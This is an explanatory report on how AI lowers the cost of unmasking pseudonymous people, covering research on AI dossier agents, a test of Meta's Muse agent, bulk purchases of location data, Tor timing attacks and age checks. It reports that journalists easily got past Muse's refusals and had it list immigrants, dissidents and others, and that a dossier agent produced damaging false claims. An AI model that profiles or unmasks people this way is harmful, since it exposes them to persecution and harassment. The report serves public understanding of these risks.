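Desai and colleagues found that most factual claims in the models' explanations were true. A model with search tools found outside support for 96% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. But a true observation about a text may have played no part in a model's guess about the author. On a related task, deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict on the prose of 97% of documents. The points they cited as decisive overlapped much less, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical.

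The reasons may still improve the model's answer when it writes them first. Asking for observations first made GPT-6.1 Sol more than ten points more accurate on one part of that task. But a writer cannot rely on an explanation to learn which habit gave them away, and an employer who pastes in an anonymous complaint should not treat a convincing explanation as a second piece of evidence.

### Writers whom no model has read

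In 2024, two years before Piper's test, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern warned other pseudonymous writers that being little known would not protect them, because an attacker might still obtain their emails, school essays or social media posts. The attacker could put samples from each suspect into a model's prompt and ask which was most like the unsigned text. Gwern estimated that searching a few thousand candidates this way might cost a few dozen dollars, and warned that within a few years a pseudonym would no longer be adequate for anyone whose writing might bring persecution. Another participant in the discussion replied that a typical company or lone researcher would struggle to do this to most people, though an intelligence agency could.

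Two experiments partly support Gwern's argument. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The list contained only names, not writing samples, so most of the gain probably came from people the model already knew. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on such knowledge by training a separate small model from scratch on each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. But the researchers had whole books to train on and only eight authors to tell apart.

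In *Pseudpocalypse*, which Hacker News users discussed in July 2026, dynomight argues that far larger searches must be possible in principle. If each independent writing habit halves the number of candidates, as each fact does with micro-data, about 29 habits (29 bits) would cut the 490 million people in the main English-speaking countries to roughly one. The chance that none of N other people shares all K habits is (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴺ, which reaches 99% for this population at 35 habits.

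Dynomight estimates that a writer gives away 29 bits in 1,071 words. The estimate assigns 17 bits to traits such as age and occupation, 39 to personality and 50 to style, then guesses how quickly text reveals each kind. Dynomight admits that these numbers are made up, and more than half of the bits come from personal traits, not from style. Dynomight also concedes that the average can mislead, because a few very distinctive writers could account for most of the information while the rest remain hard to tell apart.

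The essay's forecast also assumes that the attacker extracts nearly all the information in the text. As far as dynomight could find, nobody has published a system that comes close, and general chatbots are good at the task only as a by-product of training for other things. The forecast depends on someone spending perhaps tens of millions of dollars on a specialised model.

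## The case from cost: when investigating an ordinary person becomes worth the money

Most people who might want to unmask a stranger have little to gain and far less money than the budget in dynomight's forecast. That has probably kept more pseudonymous users hidden than any precaution they took. Paleka and colleagues also begin by observing that online privacy has depended on cost, because the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation.

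The reasoning fits in one line. An attacker who cares only about the return will investigate somebody when

*p* × *g* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, and *g* is what the attacker gains from a success. Dividing both sides by *p* gives the break-even gain, *c*/*p*. If an investigation costs $300 and works half the time, a success has to be worth more than $600. If the cost falls to $16 and the chance stays the same, a success has to be worth more than $32.

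People may want to identify a pseudonymous user for reasons other than money. A jealous former partner, an employer who wants to know who wrote a hostile review and a government looking for its critics may each value a name differently. Anyone willing to pay thousands of dollars to find a particular person could already do so. The people newly at risk from cheaper methods are those whose exposure is worth something to somebody, but less than an investigation used to cost.

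### A dossier for about $100

Paleka and colleagues measured the cost of investigating a person with an agent they built. The agent starts with a name and enough detail to tell the person from namesakes, then writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, the agent consulted public registers, photographs and commercial databases as well as what people post about themselves. The databases included services that search old data leaks, so a home address that someone never posted may still be found in a customer list stolen from a shop.

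Besides running ordinary web searches, the agent guessed subdomains (separate sections of a website with their own addresses) and inferred time zones from Git commits (dated records of changes to code).

About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost roughly $100. Readers gave the dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Their median estimate was that a human would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, though 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

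About 80% of the readers found at least one fact that they thought extremely hard to discover, and the median reader counted 11 surprising findings. Antipov describes one dossier that revealed a family tie to a senior military officer and another that mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. These relatives had presumably not volunteered. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, quotes a volunteer whose dossier gave the dates of two relationships and so exposed an affair the volunteer thought was well hidden. Another volunteer's dossier contained a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, appeared nowhere online. In the questionnaire, 27% of readers thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

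The 30-hour estimate is the least reliable of these figures. At the $72 an hour that investigators in the study charged on average, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, making the agent about 22 times cheaper. But the volunteers were guessing how long the work takes, and most of them had probably never done it. A long document full of surprises may also look like more work than it was. The figures leave out about 50 people who did not finish the process, and including them would shift the averages if they found their dossiers dull or too upsetting to read through.

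### Three investigators and seven volunteers

Besides using the volunteers' guesses, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional private investigators. The investigators and the agent got the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, so the agent was compared with people who already had some help from AI.

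The investigators worked for about four hours on each case, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, which the researchers describe as 18 times cheaper. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

The conditions favoured the agent. The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain records that are not online, and a phone call to a neighbour would often settle a question about somebody's family. Four hours is also short for a private investigation, and the press accounts do not report what the investigators would have scored with more time. The result therefore shows a large saving on online research, the part of the job an attacker would want to repeat thousands of times, but not how the agent compares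 with a full investigation.

Seven people is also a very small sample, so one unusually exposed or private volunteer could change the score substantially. Answers about the same person depend on each other, because finding a spouse's name may lead to the children, the wedding date and the house. The 88 questions therefore provide much less information than 88 questions about 88 people would.

The volunteers may also have been easier to investigate than most people. The examples suggest that at least some had the kind of technical or academic career that leaves a long public trail, including Git commits and personal websites that most people don't have. An agent investigating a retired bus driver might find little, or might find just as much in property records and a grandchild's posts. On the other hand, people with a great deal to hide are probably less willing to let researchers investigate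 them, so the study may understate how much damage a dossier can do to them.

### One person, then 100,000

Suppose a particular answer about a former partner would be worth $200 to somebody. If the answer is as easy to find as the average one in the study, an investigator has a 55% chance of finding it for $284. The break-even gain is $516, so hiring the investigator isn't worthwhile. The agent has the same chance for $16, which lowers the break-even gain to $29. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success, but the extra $54 is worth paying only if the answer is worth more than about $235.

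An attacker who investigates people in bulk will find nothing useful about most of them. For illustration, the table assumes that one investigation in a hundred produces something the attacker can use. Its last row uses the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per attempt to identify the owner of a pseudonymous account.

| Method | Cost for one person | Cost for 100,000 people | Break-even gain per success |
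|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, about four hours | $284 | $28.4 million | $28,400 |
| Agent, same score | $16 | $1.6 million | $1,600 |
| Agent, higher score | $70 | $7 million | $7,000 |
| Dossier by a human, 30 hours | $2,160 | $216 million | $216,000 |
| Dossier by the agent | $100 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Agent naming a pseudonymous account | $1 to $4 | $100,000 to $400,000 | $100 to $400 |

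If each success brought in $5,000, the attacker would collect $5 million from the 1,000 successes. The $16 investigations would make a profit of $3.4 million, the $100 dossiers would lose $5 million, and the investigators would lose $23.4 million. AI therefore does not make every kind of mass investigation profitable. The outcome depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for attackers outside a laboratory. Attackers can improve their odds by spending in stages, with a cheap search of everybody and a full dossier only for the few who look promising.

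A shortage of investigators can also limit this work, even when there is money to pay them. At 30 hours each, 100,000 dossiers would take 3 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 full-time investigators. Few organisations apart from governments could find that many people, and a government would have to take them off other work. This limit is the background to the researchers' warning that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and other actors unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. A government does not need each dossier to earn anything, and $10 million is a small sum for a government.

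The simple condition leaves out some of the attacker's costs, including the cost of building the agent. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues withheld theirs because others could misuse it. If building one costs *F* and the attacker uses it on *n* people, the cost per person is *c* + *F*/*n*. Spending $1 million on development adds $10 per person for 100,000 targets, but makes the project too expensive for someone interested in one neighbour. Developing Dynomight's specialised stylometry model is a cost of the same kind. Spending $50 million to identify one person would be absurd, but across 100 million accounts it comes to 50 cents each.

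An attacker may also have to spend money after finding a target. If exploiting each one costs *e*, the condition becomes *p* × (*g* − *e*) > *c*. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimates how far AI agents could reduce this cost in romance scams, where criminals spend a long time winning a victim's trust. In a simulation, moderately sized open-source models did the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. The leading commercial models' safety features held up against such use, and very small models were not capable enough. The paper does not cover deanonymisation, and a simulation cannot establish how much money real victims would hand over. But cheaper labour would leave scammers more money to spend on finding victims. If a scam brings in $500, cutting its labour cost from $400 to $40 raises the amount left for finding a victim from $100 to $460.

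### Who pays for the mistakes

Nearly every dossier contained errors, and about 97% of the 89 readers found at least one. According to Antipov, when the researchers checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. The dossiers are long, and a text with a hundred or more statements will usually contain a mistake even if each statement is very likely to be right.

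Some of the mistakes were funny, as when the agent decided that a Facebook page in the name of a family's cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. But 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements the study assessed could have done major harm. In one dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could end a career.

Suppose a dossier contains 300 separate statements. About nine would be false, and on average slightly more than one of those nine could do major harm. An attacker who ordered 100,000 dossiers would then hold more than 100,000 false and potentially ruinous statements about real people. The volunteers could spot the cat because they knew their own families. An employer or a police officer reading about a stranger lacks that knowledge, and the true statements around a false one make it more believable.

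The cost condition leaves out the harm that errors do to the people investigated, because the attacker does not bear it. A blackmailer who relies on a false accusation will probably fail, so blackmailers have some reason to care about accuracy. But an employer who screens 500 applicants and quietly drops those with worrying dossiers loses almost nothing by being wrong about a few. Errors therefore do little to discourage this kind of screening, and they can hurt people who had nothing to hide.

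### From a name to a pseudonym and back

The agent in this study started with a name, so the $100 does not include the cost of identifying a pseudonymous user. Pseudonymous users usually worry about an attacker who knows their account but not their name. That attacker has a harder problem, because they must first pick one person out of a large pool of candidates.

The study still bears on pseudonymity, because an investigation that starts with a person's name can uncover their pseudonymous accounts. 爱范儿 reports that the agent found a pseudonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for a long time, and Antipov also writes that it tied such accounts to real people. Neither gives the number of volunteers with pseudonymous accounts or the number of accounts the agent found, so recall can't be calculated. The finding matters most to people whose names are already known to someone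 with a motive to investigate them, such as an employee whose manager wonders what they write after work.

An attacker can also use the two kinds of attack in sequence. Suppose an attacker paid $4 for each of Lermen and colleagues' 338 attempts to name Hacker News users, then ordered a $100 dossier on each of the 251 people the agent named, 226 of them correctly. The total would be $26,452, or about $117 for each correctly named user, and nearly all of it would go on the dossiers. Twenty-five of the dossiers would describe people unconnected to the accounts. If the accounts were harder to identify, or the base rate were lower, a larger share of the dossiers would describe the wrong person.

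### People-search without the skill

Someone investigating one person cannot spread the cost of building an agent over many targets, but can use one that a company has already built. Businesses openly sell this kind of research. Nyne's *Intelligence Dossier*, a product page, advertises an AI-written briefing on any person in under 60 seconds, covering their career and social media presence, with "personality insights" and suggestions for conversation. The customer supplies a name and preferably a company or city. The page is evidence that such a service is on sale, but not that the briefings are accurate.

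The general-purpose agents that technology companies now offer the public may matter more. In September 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and make purchases. Journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking it to find members of particular groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers in state schools, election workers, Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Antipov's *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (2026) summarises their findings. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request, drawing on posts, comments, profile descriptions and former usernames, and sometimes added a full name or an employer from the wider web. The journalists used ordinary requests and needed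 no special tools or experience of such research.

The journalists also tested Muse on pseudonymous accounts. In one case it named a person whom news organisations had not identified because of fears of persecution. In another it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person using the username and information on the open web. Muse sometimes refused to compile a list because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but the refusals were inconsistent and the journalists could easily get past them. Meta's terms forbid using its AI services for surveillance or to violate people's privacy.

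These few successes came from two days of attempts. Antipov's summary does not include the number of failed attempts or how many of the listed people belonged to the group, so the tests do not give a value for *p*. They do suggest that investigating some targets now takes an attacker only a few minutes of typing, so idle curiosity or a passing grudge is reason enough to look.

Muse also has an advantage over other companies' assistants in searching Facebook and Instagram posts, because Meta does not give outsiders a general tool for doing so. The difficulty of searching those posts was a source of practical obscurity. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, and a second agent must ask permission before it takes sensitive actions. These safeguards mainly protect the user and do little for the people the user searches for, who may never have used Muse.

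Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a WIRED report that Muse's internal instructions direct it to keep a profile of each of the user's friends, relatives and colleagues and to update the profiles every hour. This memory serves one user, and the report gives no sign that strangers can search it. Still, friends often know both a person's legal name and their pseudonym. If one of them connects a message archive to such an agent, the agent could record the link between the two names, however careful the pseudonym's owner has been.

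## The case from bulk surveillance: records that tie browsing to a person

Someone who reads a forum but never posts there gives a language model no text to profile. Their visits still leave records with internet providers, advertisers and the forum itself, usually under a number, such as a device identifier, instead of a name. Identifying the reader requires matching a record of the visits with another record that shows whose number it is. Different companies often hold the two records, so readers' anonymity has depended on nobody combining them.

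### The traces a visit leaves

An internet provider can identify its own customers most easily, because it gives each connection an IP address, the number a website needs to send pages back, and has the customer's name and billing address. Most websites now encrypt their pages, so the provider can usually see that a customer visited a support site for gamblers but not what they read there.

Network operators also keep flow records, which list the two IP addresses in a connection, the time and the amount of data sent, but not the content. A single flow record doesn't identify anyone, but someone who holds millions of them can follow one address from site to site. If the user gave a name on just one of those sites, that is enough to identify the household. The method works less well for phones, because mobile companies often put many customers behind one address.

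In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the US National Security Agency acknowledged buying flow records, including records of connections that began and ended inside the United States. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites press reports that several branches of the US military bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In some cases the database reportedly includes browsing history and the contents of communications.

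Phones also have an advertising identifier, a long number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, explains how companies obtain it. Whenever an app or website has space for an advertisement, an automated auction sells the space in less than a second, and dozens or hundreds of firms receive data about the user to help them decide whether to bid. The data can include the identifier, the app, the user's location and their presumed interests. This happens a few hundred times a day for the average European. A surveillance company can join the auctions just to collect the data, or buy it from a broker. The US Federal Trade Commission says the identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers, although the advertising industry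 has long described them as anonymous.

A shared login can tie an anonymous account to a person with no broker involved. The journalist James Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA, imagines a government crackdown on protesters in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), an essay for the AI publication Transformer. In his scenario, someone exposes their anonymous social media account by connecting it to a shop for a discount, or by using it once to log in to a delivery service. The delivery company then has the account on file next to a name and home address. Others learn of the match only if the company sells, shares or loses its records.

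Fingerprinting works even if the user deletes cookies and resets the advertising identifier. A website can read a browser's language, time zone, screen size and fonts, and check how the device's graphics hardware draws a test image. Suppose one browser in 10 shares a user's time zone, one in 20 the screen size, one in 50 the fonts and one in 100 the graphics result. If these traits were independent, only one browser in a million would match on all four, which is equivalent to halving the candidate pool about 20 times. In practice they narrow the pool less because they overlap. For example, everyone with the same phone model has the same screen and graphics chip.

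In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected fingerprints from about 470,000 browsers that visited a test page and found that 84% were unique. People who visit such a page probably have more unusual settings than most. A French team published a similar study in 2018 of two million visitors to a popular website and found that only about a third had unique fingerprints, with a lower share among phones. Fingerprints that aren't unique can still be useful, since one shared by a thousand browsers will usually tell apart the four members of a household behind one IP address.

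### From a number to a front door

Location records can tie a number to a person even if no company supplies a name. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times are enough to single out most people, and an analyst can choose especially informative ones. For example, the addresses where a phone spends its nights and weekdays reveal its owner's home and workplace.

Citizen Lab studied Webloc, a product built for this kind of analysis that the American company Penlink now sells. According to a 2021 proposal to the police in El Salvador, Webloc offered location records from up to 500 million mobile devices. A customer can list every phone that was in a chosen area, or follow one phone over time. An example screen in the proposal shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone. Some had sent 81 GPS positions in five days, and the system had located him another 110 times from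 nearby Wi-Fi networks. The proposal describes finding the person behind the device as vital and recommends checking where the phone is during the day and at night. It adds that the names of Wi-Fi networks can reveal a surname. In an internal report, police in Tucson, Arizona, described how they had used Webloc to find the apartment and workplace of a man and his partner.

In 2021, Webloc's records also listed the apps on each phone. A customer who had traced a phone to a home could therefore learn that someone there used a particular dating or health app, but not what they read in it.

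Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, without age, gender, interests or websites visited, and that its suppliers obtain users' consent. Citizen Lab could not verify these claims, and cited a Penlink-branded document from 2025 that advertises "demographic insights". Citizen Lab identified customers including Hungarian domestic intelligence, the US immigration agency ICE and several American police departments. Of the British police forces that answered its requests for information, five said they held no information on Webloc and 39 would neither confirm nor deny having any.

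Much of the location data on the advertising market is wrong, and Apple's limits on tracking have reduced the supply. Citizen Lab argues that this matters little in targeted surveillance, because the data only has to include the target's records. The errors matter more when someone lists every phone near a protest, because the list will include people who were somewhere else.

### What a VPN and Tor hide

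A virtual private network (VPN) sends its customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server, which passes it on to the website. Tor is free software that sends traffic through three volunteer-run relays, called the guard, middle and exit. *Πώς σπάει η ανωνυμία στον Tor Browser και τρόποι προστασίας* (2026), a guide from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, explains that no relay can identify both the user and their destination.

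| Connection | What the internet provider sees | What the website sees | Who can link the customer to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The customer and the site's name | The customer's IP address | The provider, or the site with the provider's help |
| VPN | The customer and the VPN company | The VPN company's IP address | The VPN company, or anyone watching both sides of its server |
| Tor | The customer and a guard relay | An exit relay's IP address | Anyone watching both ends of the route |

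These tools hide the network address and little else. A user who logs in to an account that has their phone number on file can be identified no matter how many relays the traffic passes through. A VPN does not change the browser's fingerprint, whereas Tor Browser tries to make all its users look alike. Neither stops other apps on a phone from reporting its location.

Tor also does little to disguise when data moves. If a burst of data leaves someone's home and a burst of similar size reaches a forum from an exit relay half a second later, an observer who sees both can guess that they belong together. Suppose 10,000 people are using Tor at that moment and the comparison wrongly matches one in a hundred of them. The observer has about 100 wrong candidates after one session, one after two and probably none after three, provided the errors are independent. Someone who returns to the same forum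 every evening under the same name is therefore much easier to identify than someone who visits once.

German police have used timing in this way. In September 2024 the broadcaster NDR reported that investigators pursuing an administrator of a child abuse site had watched Tor relays for long periods and worked back to the relay he used to enter the network. A court then ordered the phone company Telefónica to identify which of its customers were connecting to that relay. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, replied that the suspect had apparently used a long-retired messaging program without a newer protection against this attack. The surveillance, which took place between 2019 and 2021, shows that the method could work against someone who stayed online for long periods with old software, but it gives little indication of the risk to an ordinary user of the current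 version.

Police and researchers have since found several ways around the network. In November 2026, Antipov reported in *Луковая маршрутизация не спасла. Tor Browser заставили выдать настоящий IP-адрес пользователя* that specialists had made Tor Browser reveal a user's real IP address without attacking the relays. Payments can also expose users. According to Clubic's *La police affirme avoir trouvé comment remonter des paiements en Monero* (2026), Norwegian police say they can trace some payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. They say this led to the arrest of 28 men in June. The arrests are documented, but the method is the police's own claim. Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, reports a much larger operation by Europol and police in 14 countries. Such totals are poor evidence that police can defeat Tor itself, because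 sellers can also be caught through payments and deliveries.

In October 2026, attackers hijacked more than 300 Tor exit relays and stole passwords from people who accepted a changed security key when logging in to remote servers (The Hacker News, *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections*, 2026). Cimpanu (2026), in *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes*, puts the share at more than a tenth of all exit relays. An exit relay cannot see a user's address, so the hijack alone would not reveal who was browsing.

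The threat would be more serious if the same attacker also ran a tenth of the guards. Tor keeps each user on the same guard for months but changes the exit often. If traffic were spread evenly over the relays, nine users in ten would have an honest guard and be safe from this attacker until their guard changed. For the other tenth, each new route would have a 10% chance of using a hostile exit, and after 40 routes the chance of having used at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%.

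### Collecting without a suspect

A government can collect records on everyone itself, make companies keep them, or buy them. Governments that collect records directly usually do so through bulk interception, in which an agency copies traffic from cables and searches it later. British law allows this under warrants that name no individual, as long as the main aim is to obtain communications that involve people overseas. Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress restricted the programme and later ended it, but Just Security notes that foreign intelligence programmes still sweep up Americans' communications without a warrant.

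Retention laws leave the records with the companies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows ministers to order providers to keep, for up to a year, a list of the internet services each customer connects to. Australia requires providers to keep communications records for two years but leaves out browsing history. The European Union's highest court struck down its retention law in 2014. These laws matter to a pseudonymous reader mainly because they determine how far back investigators can look once they become interested in somebody.

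Government agencies can avoid many of the legal limits on demanding records by buying them. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google. The ruling covers even short periods of tracking, according to EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (Crocker and Lynch, 2026). But Just Security reports that US agencies hold that the rule applies only when they compel a company to hand over data, not when they pay for it. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not take it up.

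Official documents confirm that American agencies buy such data. ODNI (2022) is a report on the practice by advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, it found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying, what types it included or what they were doing with it. The policy that followed, ODNI (2024), calls the purchases lawful and valuable but acknowledges that the data can reveal "sensitive and intimate personal details". Just Security objects that the policy lets each agency decide which of its data is sensitive.

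*Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, reports that in 2023 the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) testified that it was not then buying location data derived from advertising. By March 2026, the bureau had told the Senate that it was buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, writes that the intelligence agencies published their first report on purchased data in September 2026, which widened the transparency gap between them and federal law enforcement.

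Interface found less openness in Europe. It surveyed people who oversee intelligence agencies in eleven democracies, and all but one delegation said that nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for data. None could block such a contract. Norway's oversight body has ruled that its intelligence service lacked a legal basis for buying metadata. France's foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law that would let it buy browsing data, but parliament has not passed one. Interface suspects that the French service has found other ways to get the data, but has not documented this.

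Claims about AI and purchased data are harder to verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. In a statement published by Anthropic, he argued that current law already lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. EPIC, a privacy group, cites a New York Times account of private negotiations, which reported that the government had specifically wanted Anthropic to allow bulk analysis of such data. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who responded to the concerns by saying that his department is "not the FBI".

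### Reading what nobody read

Ball argues that most surveillance data used to go unread, and that AI has removed this protection, so only policy and budgets now stand in the way of pervasive surveillance. When he reported on Snowden's leaks, the NSA had spent billions of dollars on bulk collection, but could show Congress only that it had helped to catch one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. He adds that London has cameras everywhere and nobody watches what they record. His crackdown scenario is hypothetical, and he presents it as a warning.

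*The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* (Bellaby, 2024) describes AI as a solution to intelligence agencies' "data collection bottleneck". According to Just Security, older platforms, such as those from the data analysis company Palantir, mostly linked datasets through shared identifiers, such as a name or phone number. Language models can also suggest that two records concern the same person because their contents fit together.

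Suppose an agency has bought location records that place a phone at a small clinic on a Tuesday. That evening, a pseudonymous forum account complained about a three-hour wait without naming the clinic. The two records share no identifier, so an older system would not have linked them. A model could work out which clinics fit the complaint, find the phones that stayed for three hours, and rank them by how well their other movements match the account's other posts. An analyst could have done the same for one account, but not for every account on the forum.

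An analyst can also start with a trait and look for everybody who has it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can infer people's traits from the advertisements they see, which people hardly think of as a record. The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who had installed a browser plug-in that copied their Facebook advertisements between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model described each of about 435,000 advertisements, drew conclusions from each browsing session and combined these into a profile of each volunteer. The researchers then compared the profiles with what the volunteers had said about themselves.

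| Trait | Model correct | Random guesses in line with national figures | Always guessing the commonest national answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 49.9% | 36.5% |
| Age bracket | 41.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Education | 44.9% | 26.6% | 21.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Income bracket | 9.1% | 8.3% | 9.3% |

The model's guesses about age were usually close even when wrong, missing by less than one bracket on average. It picked the right income bracket about as often as random guessing did, but its guesses were closer to the truth, missing by 2.7 brackets on average, compared with 4.1 for random guessing and 3.1 for always guessing the most common national bracket. Comparing the model with guesses based on national figures exaggerates its success on some traits, because the volunteers were unlike the population. Always guessing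 the gender that is more common nationally would have been right for only 36.5% of them, so always guessing the other would have scored 63.5%, about 11 points below the model. The most popular party choice nationally matched 3.1% of the volunteers. The rest were divided among four other answers, so always guessing the most common of these would have scored at least 24%, and possibly as much as the model did.

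Six people who tried the same task on 100 single sessions identified gender correctly in 74% of them, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 76% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5. All the models matched or beat the people on party preference, though the differences are small with so few sessions. The comparison is inexact because the people looked at images while the models read text descriptions. The researchers estimated that the model cost 223 times less than the people, which matters more for bulk surveillance than a few points of accuracy.

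These traits could help an attacker choose between candidates already found through other records, but they would not identify anybody by themselves. The study's categories allow 16,800 combinations, so each would fit more than 1,000 Australian adults on average, even if the model got every trait right. An attacker would also first need to see the advertisements, and the researchers warn that an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could copy them. In UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Chen advises caution with extensions but adds that people cannot easily opt out of the advertising system.

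There is less evidence of how intelligence agencies use such methods. Privacy International, a British campaign group, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements for its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. It concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can likely map relationships and track and predict movement. The agencies have confirmed less. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise material and to help "identify key information in a sea of data", but did not say whose data. Privacy International also found that British rules on AI exempt the intelligence agencies from many requirements, and it suspects that most other countries' agencies work with similarly few restraints.

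Making records easier to analyse does not solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose an agency screens 50 million people for 500 who are planning an attack, using a model that flags 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about 0.1% of those flagged would be plotters. The innocent people could face consequences that Just Security lists, such as extra scrutiny at the border or a place on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

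The low base rate causes this result and may help explain why the NSA had so little to show Congress. Political opinions are much more common than terrorist plots. If 5 million of the same 50 million people had criticised the government, an equally accurate model would flag 4.95 million critics and 450,000 others, a precision of 92%. Bulk records are therefore likely to be much more useful for finding a government's critics than for finding terrorists.

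## The case from regulation: age and identity checks

Someone who holds bulk records still has to work out which person each record refers to. An identity check can link an account to a person from the start, because the user provides a name or a face to open it. Few democratic governments have tried to ban pseudonyms. Most of the new laws aim to keep children away from pornography or social media, but a website has to check adults too in order to tell which visitors are children.

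### How a rule for children reaches adults

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires some online services to check users' ages. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), written for Parliament by the communications regulator, Ofcom, explains that services where users can post must assess whether children are likely to use them. Ofcom expects most services without strong age checks to count as likely to be used by children. If such a service allows pornography, or posts promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must use "highly effective" checks to keep children from seeing them. Adults may still view this material, but they have to prove their age first.

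The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, the services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be adults. The rest presumably included some adults whom the system could not place safely above the age limit, but Ofcom could not tell how many of them passed a second check.

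The number of checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined. Ofcom thinks this is because many services attach the result to an account or device, so users need not repeat the check. Someone who takes a new name for each activity, as privacy engineers advise, may therefore have to pass a check each time, while someone who keeps one pseudonym may need only one check. Each check is another chance for somebody to link the names.

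Platforms can spare some adults from showing a document by inferring their age from past activity. For example, an account opened in 2010 almost certainly belongs to an adult. But this is attribute inference, so these users avoid showing a document only because the platform has profiled them. Ofcom also has "serious doubts" about how well some age-inference systems work.

American bills can have a similar effect without mentioning identity documents. EFF's *Tell Congress* argues that the KIDS Act, a package of child safety measures, would do this despite an explicit statement that it does not require age verification. Companies would need to know which users are under 18 to meet several of the bill's duties, and EFF expects most to protect themselves by collecting driving licences or passports.

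### What each method reveals

The methods differ in who learns the user's name and in whether anyone can connect one visit with another.

| Method | What the user supplies | Who learns what | Who could link visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-age estimate | A live image | The checking company sees a face, and the site gets an age result | The checking company, if it keeps images |
| Document match | An identity document and a live image | The checking company learns the legal name, birth date and face | The checking company, if it records which site asked |
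| Bank record | Permission for the bank to confirm age | The bank knows the name and may learn who asked | The bank or the checking company |
| Phone or card record | A phone or card number | The checking company gets a number that other databases tie to a name | Anyone who collects the same number from several sites |
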